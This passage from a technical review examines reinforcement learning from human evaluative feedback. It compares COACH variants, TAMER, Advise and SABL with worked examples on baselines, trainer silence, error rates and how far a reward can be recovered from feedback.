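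COACH's plain policy gradient is safer. Chung and colleagues proved a more favourable result for it with two actions, though in their experiments a low baseline made it commit early too. Human trainers may well create the same risk, since about 70 per cent of the signals people gave the baking robot Sophie were positive.

### Delayed feedback and eligibility traces

People usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, so Real-time COACH, the version for fast-moving learners, applies each signal to the action the learner took a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of the update directions ∇π/π for recent actions. Older entries shrink by a factor λ at every step, and each new signal multiplies the whole total. An action therefore gets credit for f + λf′ + λ²f″ + …, where f is the feedback on that action and f′, f″ and so on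 are the feedback on the actions that follow.

If the trainer reports the advantage exactly, the later feedback adds only noise, because the advantages of the policy's own actions average to zero in every state. If the trainer's baseline is wrong, the error in the later feedback counts towards the earlier action and no longer cancels, because different actions lead to different futures.

In the earlier example of the flat with a corridor, a training run ends when the robot enters the warm room. Suppose Ana reports the advantage but adds 0.5 to every signal as encouragement. With λ = 0, the bonus cancels. With λ = 0.95, entering the warm room is credited with a single bonus of 0.5. If the robot tends to keep pacing after it turns back, turning back is credited with 0.5 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 10. The robot therefore learns to turn back unless the true advantage of entering exceeds that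 of turning back by at least 9.5. Ana's bonus has created a positive reward cycle, one of the problems COACH was meant to avoid.

Subtracting 0.5 from every signal instead pushes the robot to end the run as soon as it can, even through a bad exit. If Ana is strict in only one room, the robot learns to avoid that room.

The choice of λ is therefore partly an assumption about the trainer. A value of 0 suits a trainer who judges an action by where it will lead, while a value near 1 suits one who rewards results as they arrive.

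### Misjudging what the learner will do next

Q depends on what the learner does after the action, which the trainer has to guess from the learner's past behaviour. A wrong guess can change the difference in Q between two actions as well as the baseline.

Suppose Ana still expects her robot to cross back and forth forever, so her feedback favours waiting in the cold room. If the robot has learned to stay in the warm room once it gets there, crossing is now worth 8 and waiting at most 7.2. COACH then moves the robot away from the behaviour she wants, and no choice of baseline can fix this.

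It does less harm if Ana is optimistic and judges each action as if the robot will behave perfectly afterwards. She then compares a value of 8 for crossing with 7.2 for waiting, whatever the robot does next. This comparison puts the actions in the right order, although it doesn't give their advantages under the robot's current policy. If the robot learns each state separately, every update favours, on average, the action Ana wants. So COACH can also learn from the foresighted trainer that TAMER requires, even if that trainer never considers how the robot has been behaving.

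### The grid simulation

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with two other algorithms on a grid of eight by five cells. The learner started in one corner and had to reach the other end of the same row, but the six cells in between were forbidden. One rival was TAMER. The other was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that treats feedback as reward. A program provided three kinds of feedback:

- Task feedback was +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise.
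- Action feedback was the same, with an additional +1 for each move that matched an optimal policy.
- Improvement feedback was the exact advantage of each move under the learner's current policy.

They ran each combination 99 times and reported the median number of steps to the goal.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | learned well | could fail to learn | poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
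| Action | did badly because of positive reward cycles | best | slightly worse than TAMER |
| Improvement | 14% of runs still doing badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this simulation, in their survey, that convergence depends critically on whether the trainer gives the kind of feedback the algorithm assumes. COACH was the most versatile of the three, but it worked with task feedback only after the researchers raised λ, and a designer who does not know what kind of feedback to expect would not know to raise it. The improvement feedback was also more accurate than any person's could be, because the program giving it could read the learner's policy.

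MacGlashan and colleagues also misprint TAMER's update as α × f, when it is actually α × (f − current prediction). Without the subtraction, the learner adds up all the feedback for an action instead of estimating how much the action usually gets. If the simulation used the printed formula, the 29 per cent result is for this different learner, not TAMER.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found some independent evidence that TAMER has difficulty learning from the advantage. In their paper, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, which prints the update with its error term, TAMER struggled on a ten-by-ten grid. However, they ran each algorithm only ten times, and they argue that TAMER should in principle succeed if it can keep up with the changing feedback.

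### The robot study and the unlearning case

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a games controller to give feedback of −1, +1 or +4. For −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so an action lost half its credit in less than half a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier kept about 70 per cent of its credit, and one press could reinforce almost everything the robot had done in the session.

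COACH learned all five behaviours in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones, such as following a pink ball, but failed at two that the trainer taught in parts. In one, the robot had to travel back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. The trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away, then to do the same with the cylinder, but TAMER forgot some of the first lesson while learning the second. In the other, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then gave feedback of +4. TAMER had no way to credit such a long stretch of behaviour.

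The study shows that COACH can work on a physical robot with a noisy camera, but it gives little evidence of how well ordinary people could train one. The only trainer was a co-author, who deliberately used the techniques COACH was built to exploit. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the results as qualitative and report no scores.

The robot also used a variant of the update that is sensitive to the trainer's baseline. It changed the preference for the chosen action directly, in proportion to the feedback, instead of following the gradient of the policy. Suppose the learner takes an action worth 10 with probability 0.9 and an action worth 0 with probability 0.1. With a baseline of 5, its preference for the better action over the worse one changes by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × (−5) = +5 on average. With a baseline of 12, it changes by 0.9 × (−2) − 0.1 × (−12) = −0.6, so the stricter trainer makes the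 learner worse. The original update gives +0.9 in both cases. The co-author's success therefore depended on giving feedback around a suitable zero point, although the theory suggests a trainer need not do this.

To explain why TAMER forgot behaviours, MacGlashan and colleagues built a case in which praise made it unlearn one. The robot had to stay still whenever the ball was present and drive forward when only the cylinder was present. The trainer taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

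Suppose TAMER predicted feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. With a step size of 0.6, a single reward of +1 changes the prediction for staying by 0.6 × (1 − 5) = −2.4, to 2.6. This is less than 3, so the robot drives. COACH would have made staying more likely, as it does after any positive feedback. The TAMER formula printed for the grid simulation would also have made staying more likely, by raising the prediction to 5.6, so it cannot describe the TAMER that ran on the robot.

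Whether TAMER or COACH responds correctly depends on what the trainer meant. TAMER was wrong to lower its prediction if +1 meant "yes, carry on", but right if the trainer was using a fixed scale and had decided that staying deserved 1 instead of 5. The robot's trainer meant "carry on", but would have given the same +1 in either case.

### Deep COACH

Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in Minecraft, where two of them taught a learner to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Each task took fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but needed many signals before its behaviour changed. On the patrol task it often stopped, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. The comparison rests on five trials of one task and three of the other, and the researchers left tests with untrained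 people for later.

Some of the practical changes in Deep COACH undermine COACH's tolerance of different baselines. Its feedback can only be −1, 0 or +1, so it has the problem with strict and generous trainers described earlier. It also always takes the action it considers most likely to be right, because the trainers found it hard to judge a learner that kept making random moves. But the baseline cancels only if the learner sometimes takes the other actions. If the strict trainer's learner always takes the better action, it gets only negative feedback for it and moves towards the worse one.

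Deep COACH also stores and reuses every feedback signal, although feedback on an old policy may not suit the current one. It adjusts for changes in how likely the learner is to take each action, but this does not update the trainer's judgement of the action. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes a similar problem with the corrective-advice COACH, whose designers often keep only recent feedback because older corrections may no longer be valid.

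Arumugam and colleagues found that the original COACH sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change this. They suspect the high-dimensional images caused the problem. Another possible cause is early commitment of the kind Chung and colleagues studied. Deep COACH counters it by rewarding the policy for keeping its action probabilities close together, so that a few feedback signals can change which action is most likely.

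### E-COACH and several kinds of trainer

Designers often cannot know in advance how a trainer will give feedback. Shah and colleagues therefore looked for a single algorithm that would work with reward feedback (the immediate reward R), policy feedback (1 if the action matches the target policy and 0 otherwise) and advantage feedback. Their version, episodic COACH or E-COACH, uses a trace that does not fade and multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. They proved that it converges under all three:

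- With reward feedback, every action gets credit for all the discounted reward that follows. The average update is then the same as that of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for maximising reward.
- With policy feedback, the target policy earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …. No policy can earn more, so a learner that maximises feedback ends up with the target policy.
- With advantage feedback, the later terms average to zero and leave only the action's own advantage.

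Shah and colleagues argue that the original COACH can fail because it ignores the discount factor, γ. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. Left is better if 4 + 10γ is more than 10, so γ must be above 0.6. They say that COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left even when the trainer's γ is below 0.6.

A fading trace also discounts later feedback, which makes the example less damaging. Suppose the trainer's γ is 0.5. With λ = 0.5, COACH credits left with 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 and right with 10, so it correctly chooses right. It gets this example wrong only if λ is above 0.6.

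Matching λ to γ still leaves out the factor γᵗ, which gives less weight to updates from later in the run. MacGlashan and colleagues' derivation assumes that the learner visits states in these discounted proportions, but a learner that simply acts weights every step equally. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that without this factor, the update need not be the gradient of any objective.

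They also built an example with γ = 0 in which the average updates lead to the worst possible policy. A single parameter controls the choice between two actions, A and B, at every step. A's immediate reward is higher than B's by 2 at the first step but lower by 4 at the second, so the learner moves towards B, even though always taking B would earn −99 in total and always taking A would earn 99. A learner that discounted correctly would ignore the second step and choose A. This failure depends on different states sharing the same parameters, as they usually do in a neural network. If each state had its own parameters, the missing factor would only change how fast the learner improved in each state.

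### Whether this is a partial escape

An algorithm that works for several kinds of trainer seems to need less of a feedback model. COACH has this advantage with respect to the trainer's baseline. With λ = 0 and the original update, it needs no information about whether Ana is strict or generous, or whether her standards have risen since yesterday, provided the size of her signals stays the same and the learner keeps trying the alternatives.

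E-COACH's guarantees are weaker than they sound, because converging under reward feedback means learning whatever behaviour brings the most feedback. E-COACH would learn to walk up and down the path forever if it were taught by Ho and colleagues' state trainers, who praised any move that ended on the path. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people do not typically give one-step rewards.

The proof for policy feedback assumes that the target policy keeps earning feedback forever. Suppose Ana gives 1 for each correct move and 0 for turning back, and the run ends in the warm room. With γ = 0.9, going straight there earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while pacing between the cold room and the corridor earns 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. A robot that maximises feedback will therefore pace. The same problem made Q-learning fail in MacGlashan and colleagues' grid when the feedback rewarded each correct move. It did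 not appear in Shah and colleagues' simulation, where E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback.

E-COACH also loses the tolerance for a wrong baseline, because its trace never fades. If Ana adds 0.5 to every advantage as encouragement, the robot can collect bonuses worth 5 by pacing forever but only 0.5 by going in. E-COACH can therefore learn from trainers who give rewards, but it is less reliable with trainers who compare actions and misjudge the baseline.

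No learning rule can satisfy two trainers who give identical feedback but want different things. Ana's original corridor signals could have meant either "go to the warm room" or "keep pacing". COACH with λ = 0 would learn from them to go to the warm room, while E-COACH with γ = 0.9 would learn to pace. A designer who chooses between the two algorithms is choosing a feedback model, even if the code contains no explicit description of the trainer.

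Zhang and colleagues suggest that future algorithms might infer what kind of feedback a trainer is giving and adapt as they learn. Such an algorithm could correct a poor initial guess, but only if the learner does something that different kinds of trainer would respond to differently.

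## What silence and individual feedback habits do to the inference

Some algorithms model the trainer explicitly, with a parameter for each habit, such as how often the trainer presses the wrong button. A designer can then see what the learner assumes, and the learner can try to estimate the parameters during training. Estimation works quite well for the trainer's silence but much less well for the error rate.

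### Feedback as evidence about the target policy

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treated "right" and "wrong" as labels on actions instead of rewards. Their algorithm, Advise, describes the trainer by a consistency C, the probability that a signal matches the target policy. It also assumes that each state has exactly one correct action. The trainer therefore responds "right" to that action with probability C and to any other action with probability 1 − C. Let Δ(s,a) be the number of "right" signals for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the learner starts with no preference, Bayes' rule gives

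P(a is correct in s) ∝ (C/(1 − C))^Δ(s,a).

Suppose C = 0.8, so each signal changes the odds by a factor of 4. Ana has pressed "good" twice and "bad" once for crossing from the cold room, and "bad" once for staying there. The totals are +1 for crossing and −1 for staying, a difference of 2, so the odds that crossing is correct are 4² = 16 to 1. The action-signalling learner that Ho and colleagues tested does the same calculation with C ≈ 0.88.

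Advise multiplies these probabilities by those of an ordinary reinforcement learner that receives the task's own reward. Griffith and colleagues tested it on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated trainer. When the true C was 0.8 but the learner assumed 0.55, it learned barely faster than it did without feedback. It learned faster when it assumed C = 1 than when it assumed the true value, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare.

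Advise assumes that a trainer is equally likely to respond to right and wrong actions. Under that assumption silence carries no information, so Advise ignores it, as TAMER does.

### When silence is evidence

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, dropped that assumption. Their algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), models a trainer who first judges whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then praises actions judged correct and punishes those judged wrong, but withholds praise with probability μ₊ and punishment with probability μ₋.

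| Response | After a correct action | After a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

Dividing the middle column by the right-hand one gives the factor by which each response changes the odds that the action was correct. The ratio is (1 − ε)/ε for praise and ε/(1 − ε) for punishment. Neither depends on how often the trainer withholds feedback, but the ratio for silence does, through μ₊ and μ₋.

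Suppose Ana's error rate is 0.1, and she withholds praise 10 per cent of the time and punishment 90 per cent of the time. She is then silent after 18 per cent of correct actions (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) and 82 per cent of wrong ones (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Each silence divides the odds that the action was correct by about 4.6. Praise multiplies them by 9, so two silences outweigh one instance of praise.

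If Ana instead withholds praise 90 per cent of the time and punishment 10 per cent, the two percentages swap, and each silence multiplies the odds by 4.6. If she withholds both equally often, silence leaves the odds unchanged.

A robot that ignores silence has trouble learning from Ana if she rarely punishes. After a wrong action, she praises the robot by mistake 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent of the time and punishes it 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent of the time. These signals cancel out on average, so only her silence provides evidence against wrong actions.

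### How common each habit is

Loftin and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to chase away rats that came from twelve points around the screen. The dog could run towards any of the four edges. The researchers called trainers "balanced" if they responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones. "Reward-focused" trainers responded to more than half of the correct actions but fewer than half of the wrong ones, and "punishment-focused" trainers did the reverse. "Inactive" trainers responded to fewer than half of each. The table counts training sessions, including some from Mechanical Turk in which a robot, a snake or an arrow replaced the dog.

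| Participants | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 93 | 125 | 6 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 446 | 59 | 4 | 10 |

More than half of the volunteers' sessions were reward-focused, compared with about one in nine of the Turk workers'. The researchers had recruited some volunteers from dog-training communities, where trainers commonly reward good behaviour and ignore mistakes. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to train this way. The researchers also left out Turk sessions in which the learner got less than half of the task right, which may have removed some trainers who gave less feedback. How often people withhold punishment therefore depends on who is training, so a designer cannot rely on a single rate for people in general.

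Habits can also change within a session. In the first volunteer study, trainers used different strategies in the two halves of about 15 per cent of sessions, most often moving from reward-focused to balanced. One participant began by rewarding every correct move and ignoring mistakes, then rewarded correct moves only at random once the dog had improved. This person's silence indicated a mistake early on but was much weaker evidence of one later. SABL does not model this change.

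### Learning what a trainer's silence means

A second version of the algorithm, I-SABL, estimates the two withholding rates during training. This works because, in the model, praise and punishment mean the same thing for every trainer. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is correct in some states, the learner can check how often the trainer stayed silent there after correct and incorrect actions. It can then use silence as evidence in states where it has had little explicit feedback.

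In the second volunteer study, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for a version of SABL that ignored silence. Most of these trainers were reward-focused, so interpreting silence could help a lot. The gain would probably be smaller with the Turk workers.

In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, against 17 and 19 per cent for two learners that averaged feedback as numbers. This more striking result does not show the value of modelling silence, because that version of SABL also ignored silence. It differed from those learners in other ways, such as counting only the last signal for each action, which let trainers correct a mistake.

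Loftin and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid with 192 possible target policies. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner identified the right one.

| Learner's assumption | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| Reward-focused | 67 | 65 | usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 66 | usually failed | 51 |
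| None (I-SABL) | 44 | 69 | 76 |

Assuming the opposite of the trainer's actual habit is much worse than ignoring silence, because the learner then counts silence after a mistake as approval. I-SABL avoided this with little loss, but the task was easy because it involved only three possible habits, and the simulated trainer always had one of them.

### What teachers mean by saying nothing

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested Griffith and colleagues' method on feedback from 26 people who judged recorded games of Pac-Man. The teachers were silent about 30 per cent of the time. When they had received no instructions about silence, the learner did better if it counted silence as "good".

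The researchers then told half the teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Even with feedback from the second group, the learner performed better when it counted silence as "good". Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may naturally use silence to mean "good", and that this habit may be strong enough to persist despite contrary instructions.

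The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from the learner's scores and not from asking the teachers what they meant. The recorded moves were also better than random ones. Cederborg and colleagues found that marking every recorded move "good", with no teacher involved, worked better than marking every move "bad". Suppose 80 per cent of the moves were good and teachers were twice as likely to stay silent after a bad move as after a good one. Silence would reduce the odds that a move was good from 4:1 to 2:1. The learner would still do better to count silent moves as good, even though silence was evidence that they were bad.

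The result is therefore compatible with Loftin and colleagues' finding that many trainers withhold punishment. It also suggests that designers cannot easily control what silence means by telling teachers how it will be interpreted. Telling teachers that silence would count as "good" made their feedback less useful, lowering the learner's average score from 462 to 447 on one board and from 413 to 371 on the other. The opposite instruction made little difference.

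### Whether the error rate can be learned too

I-SABL learns the withholding rates but takes the error rate ε as given. Suppose a designer lets the learner estimate ε as well, and each state has two actions, as in Ana's flat. One explanation of her feedback is that she wants the robot to go to the warm room and stay there, and misjudges its actions 10 per cent of the time. Another is that she wants it to do the opposite in each room, and misjudges its actions 90 per cent of the time. If she withholds praise 10 per cent of the time and punishment 90 per cent, these explanations predict the following responses when the robot crosses from the cold room:

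| Response | Crossing is correct, ε = 0.1 | Crossing is wrong, ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Punishment | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Silence | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

The same is true of every action and every error rate. In SABL's general table, replacing ε with 1 − ε swaps the columns for correct and wrong actions. A target policy with error rate ε and the opposite policy with error rate 1 − ε therefore give identical probabilities for all feedback, including silence, so no amount of training can distinguish them. The same kind of ambiguity exists between an Ana who likes warmth and chooses well and an Ana who hates warmth and always chooses badly.

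Assuming that ε is below one half resolves the ambiguity. This assumption is much weaker than a full rationality model, since it requires only that Ana's judgements are right more often than wrong. It is also realistic for easy tasks. Loftin and colleagues estimated average error rates of 8.5 per cent among their volunteers and 3.4 per cent in one of the Turk studies. But they could estimate these rates only because they had chosen the task and knew the correct answers. When the learner has to infer the trainer's aim, the feedback alone cannot show whether ε is below one half.

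The assumption can also hold on average but fail in the states that matter most. If Ana is right about nearly everything but habitually underrates the benefit of leaving the cold room, a learner with a single low error rate will treat her repeated "bad" for crossing as strong evidence against crossing. Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. With C = 0.7, ten mistaken "goods" for the same action multiply its odds by about 4,800 if the learner treats them as independent, but only by 2.3 if it counts them as one opinion.

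Some learners estimate a trainer's reliability with help from another source. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extended Advise to estimate C for each of eight simulated trainers, whose true values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. All the estimates converged to the true values. A trainer who was right 20 per cent of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80 per cent, because the learner could reverse the less accurate trainer's signals.

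The learner could identify which trainers' feedback to reverse because it also received the task's reward and could compare their feedback with what it had learned from that reward. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) tested a newer version that also relied on the task's reward, again with simulated trainers. Its learner coped without being given the trainers' reliability, C, but a learner given the true C did better.

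Adding more trainers does not replace this anchor when there are two actions. If we reverse the target policy and change every trainer's C to 1 − C, the probability of their combined feedback stays the same. The feedback can show which trainers agree with one another, but deciding which group is right requires a further assumption.

### How a third action can break the symmetry

Suppose there are three actions, only one is correct, and the trainer always responds. If the trainer's error rate ε is 0.1, the trainer praises the correct action 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If ε is 0.9, the trainer praises the correct action 10 per cent of the time and each of the others 90 per cent. In both cases, the correct action is the one praised at a different rate from the other two, so the learner can find both the target policy and the error rate. The learner can't do this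 only if ε is exactly one half, when all three actions are praised equally often.

In *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) study a more general problem in which the learner receives signals of unknown meaning, such as brain scans. They point out that opposite rewards can produce identical signals. To choose between them, they assume that the learner knows of some policy that is clearly good or clearly bad. With three actions and one correct answer, choosing at random is clearly bad, because it succeeds only a third of the time. An interpretation of the signals under which random choices mostly succeed must therefore have the rewards reversed. With two actions, random choice succeeds half the time, so it can't show which interpretation is right.

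But this inference also assumes that the trainer considers only one action correct. On the tile above the start in Ho and colleagues' dog experiment, a state trainer praises two moves, up and down the path, and punishes one, right into the garden. If up is the only correct move and the error rate ε is 0.1, the probability of these three responses is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. If right is the only correct move and ε = 0.9, it is 0.9³ = 0.729. At this tile, a learner that could choose either error rate would conclude that the trainer wants the dog in the garden and is using the feedback buttons in reverse.

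Real teachers often accept more than one action. Cederborg and colleagues found that people's feedback was more useful than feedback from a simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy and punished every departure from it. They suggest this was because people recognised other ways to win. A designer who expects such teachers would be safer continuing to assume that ε is below one half, even when there are many actions.

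The learner can also break the symmetry if it knows something about what the trainer might want. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, give the example of a robot in a T-shaped maze whose user wants it to reach the end of either the left or the right arm. The robot doesn't know which end, or which of the user's signals means "correct". If it only moves left and right along the top, two opposite explanations fit the signals equally well. If it also moves up and down the stem, it can learn what the signals mean, because going up is correct for both goals. It can then use them to find out which arm the user wants.

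Ana's robot could do something similar if it knew that she never wanted it to drive into a wall. Her response to a single collision would then be some evidence of which button she uses for "bad". But the robot would have to know from some source other than her feedback that she never wanted collisions.

### Trainers who praise too much

Sophie's trainers gave more positive than negative feedback. This may be because the learner was doing well, or because the trainers withheld punishment, which SABL can model. Trainers may also have praised wrong actions, which SABL handles poorly because it assumes that they are as likely to punish a right action as to praise a wrong one.

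Suppose Ana always responds, and praises 95 per cent of correct actions but also 60 per cent of wrong ones. If the robot repeats a wrong action ten times, it typically receives six "goods" and four "bads". With an assumed error rate of 0.1, it calculates odds of 9² = 81 to 1 that the action is correct. If it used her true rates, praise would multiply the odds by only 0.95/0.6 ≈ 1.6, while punishment would divide them by 0.4/0.05 = 8. The same ten signals would then give odds of about 260 to 1 against the action.

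The robot could estimate these rates by trying both actions many times and comparing how often she praises each. It would still have to assume that she praises correct actions more often than wrong ones, because her feedback would look the same if the other action were correct and the two rates were swapped. This is a weaker assumption than that she is right more than half the time about both correct and wrong actions, which is false here because she praises most of the robot's mistakes.

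*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) tested whether a cute robot attracts more praise. Fourteen people judged recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, and half of the recordings showed clear failures. On average, people gave 1.71 positive signals for each negative one when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 when it had a cute face. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061, one-sided), but positive signals were more common than negative ones with either face.

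To correct for excessive praise, Eggers and colleagues modified TAMER to score trainers on whether they praised good actions. If a trainer's score falls too low, the learner randomly changes some positive signals to negative. In a small grid game where two-thirds of the feedback was positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18 in ten attempts. The modified version did better but stayed below zero.

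In the example with Ana, with signals of +1 and −1, her feedback averages +0.9 for a correct action and +0.2 for a wrong one. TAMER would rank the two correctly if it tried both, but a robot that starts with the wrong action may never try the other, because the predicted feedback for the untried action is still 0. Changing a fifth of her praise to punishment lowers the averages to 0.52 and −0.04, so the prediction for the wrong action eventually falls below 0 and the robot tries the other. Counting each "good" as 0.6 instead of 1 would lower the averages by the same amount without adding noise.

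Either correction requires knowing that Ana is too generous. Eggers and colleagues' learner detects this by comparing her praise with the task's own reward. A robot that has only her feedback, and has always done the same thing, cannot determine whether she praises it often because it is doing well or because she praises nearly everything.

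## What reward can be recovered from feedback

If the robot knew why Ana approves of certain actions, and not just which ones, it could work out what to do when the flat changes. Her silences, mistakes and shifting standards make her reasons harder to infer. But the robot could not recover her full reward function even if she reported the advantage of every action exactly.

### The rewards that fit exact advantages

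Suppose Ana does report every advantage A(s,a) exactly, and the robot knows its own policy, the discount factor γ and where each action leads. By definition, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. Combining the two gives

R(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Ana's feedback determines A, but V can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The advantages of the policy's own actions average to zero in every state, so under the reward built from A and V, the policy earns V(s) − γE[V(s′)] per step on average. In the discounted sum of these amounts, everything cancels except the first V(s). The chosen V is therefore the policy's value function under that reward, and the advantages are the ones Ana reported.

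The table shows three rewards that fit the advantages in Ana's flat when the robot already behaves as she wants. Each column starts from a different choice of values for the cold and warm rooms.

| State and action | Advantage | Reward if values are 8 and 10 | Reward if values are 0 and 0 | Reward if values are 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold room, cross | 0 | −1 | 0 | 10 |
| Cold room, stay | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
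| Warm room, stay | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm room, cross | −3.8 | −1 | −3.8 | −12.8 |

Under the first reward, Ana likes warmth. Under the second, she only dislikes breaking habits. Under the third, she slightly prefers a moment of sitting in the cold room to one in the warm room, but loves leaving the cold room and hates going back to it. All three rewards would always produce identical feedback, so the robot could not tell which room she prefers to sit in.

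Moving from one column to another adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is the old value function minus the new one. This change, called potential shaping, also leaves rewards ambiguous when an observer watches behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that exact advantages determine a reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which matters only if rewards can depend on where an action leads. For every policy, shaping lowers both Q and V in a state by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same. The robot therefore cannot narrow down Ana's reward by changing its policy and collecting her advantages for the new one.

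Skalse and colleagues also proved that a Boltzmann-rational person's policy leaves exactly the same ambiguity. With β = 1, Ana leaves the cold room 69 per cent of the time. The logarithm of those odds, ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8, is the difference between the advantages of crossing and staying. An observer who knew that she was Boltzmann-rational, and knew β, could learn as much about her reward by watching her as from perfect advantage feedback. Learning from her feedback requires an assumption about how she judges actions instead of one about how she chooses them.

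Other kinds of perfect feedback would determine more or less of the reward. The table includes the three kinds of feedback that Shah and colleagues considered for E-COACH, and covers rewards that depend only on the state and action.

| What the trainer reports | What the reports determine |
|---|---|
| Immediate reward, R | the whole reward function |
| Long-run value, Q, of a known policy | the whole reward function, since R = Q − γE[V(s′)] |
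| Advantage, A, of a known policy | the reward function, except for one free number per state |
| Whether the action is one of the best | which actions are best in each state, but not how bad the others are |

If Ana shifted the Q-values by an unknown amount in each state, they would determine no more than the advantages do.

### When the world changes

The numbers that feedback leaves undetermined don't change which policies are best while the robot stays in the world where Ana trained it, because they only add potential shaping to the reward. If an action starts leading to a different state than it did in training, these numbers can change which policies are best.

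Suppose the robot is at a junction, where left leads to room x and right leads to room y. The task ends after the robot has spent a moment in either room, and there is no discounting. Ana reports an advantage of 0 for left and −1 for right. Two of the rewards that fit are:

| | Neutral rooms | Costly room y |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going left | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for going right | −1 | +9 |
| Reward in room x | 0 | 0 |
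| Reward in room y | 0 | −10 |
| Total for left | 0 | 0 |
| Total for right | −1 | −1 |
| Total for right if it leads to room x | −1 | +9 |

In the second case, the right-hand passage might contain a battery charger worth 9 but lead to a damp room that does 10 worth of damage. If a builder reroutes this passage to room x, going left is still better under the first reward, but going right is better under the second, because the robot can now charge its battery without getting damp. A robot that has only learned to go left will go left in both cases.

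More generally, let d be the value of room x minus the value of room y. An advantage of −1 means the reward for going right exceeds the reward for going left by d − 1. Once both passages lead to room x, right is the better choice whenever d is more than 1. Ana's feedback at the junction contains no information about d.

Feedback inside room y might not help either. If every action there is equally bad, each has an advantage of zero, so a trainer who reports advantages exactly would give no feedback even while the damp ruined the robot.

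Feedback after the rerouting would settle the question. Both passages now lead to the same room, so the difference between their advantages is the difference between their rewards. If that difference is 9 in favour of right, d must be 10. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that unlimited ideal feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that matters in another, because some features that affect the reward may never vary in the first. Amin and Singh's remedy for learning from behaviour, observing it in more environments, therefore works for ideal feedback too.

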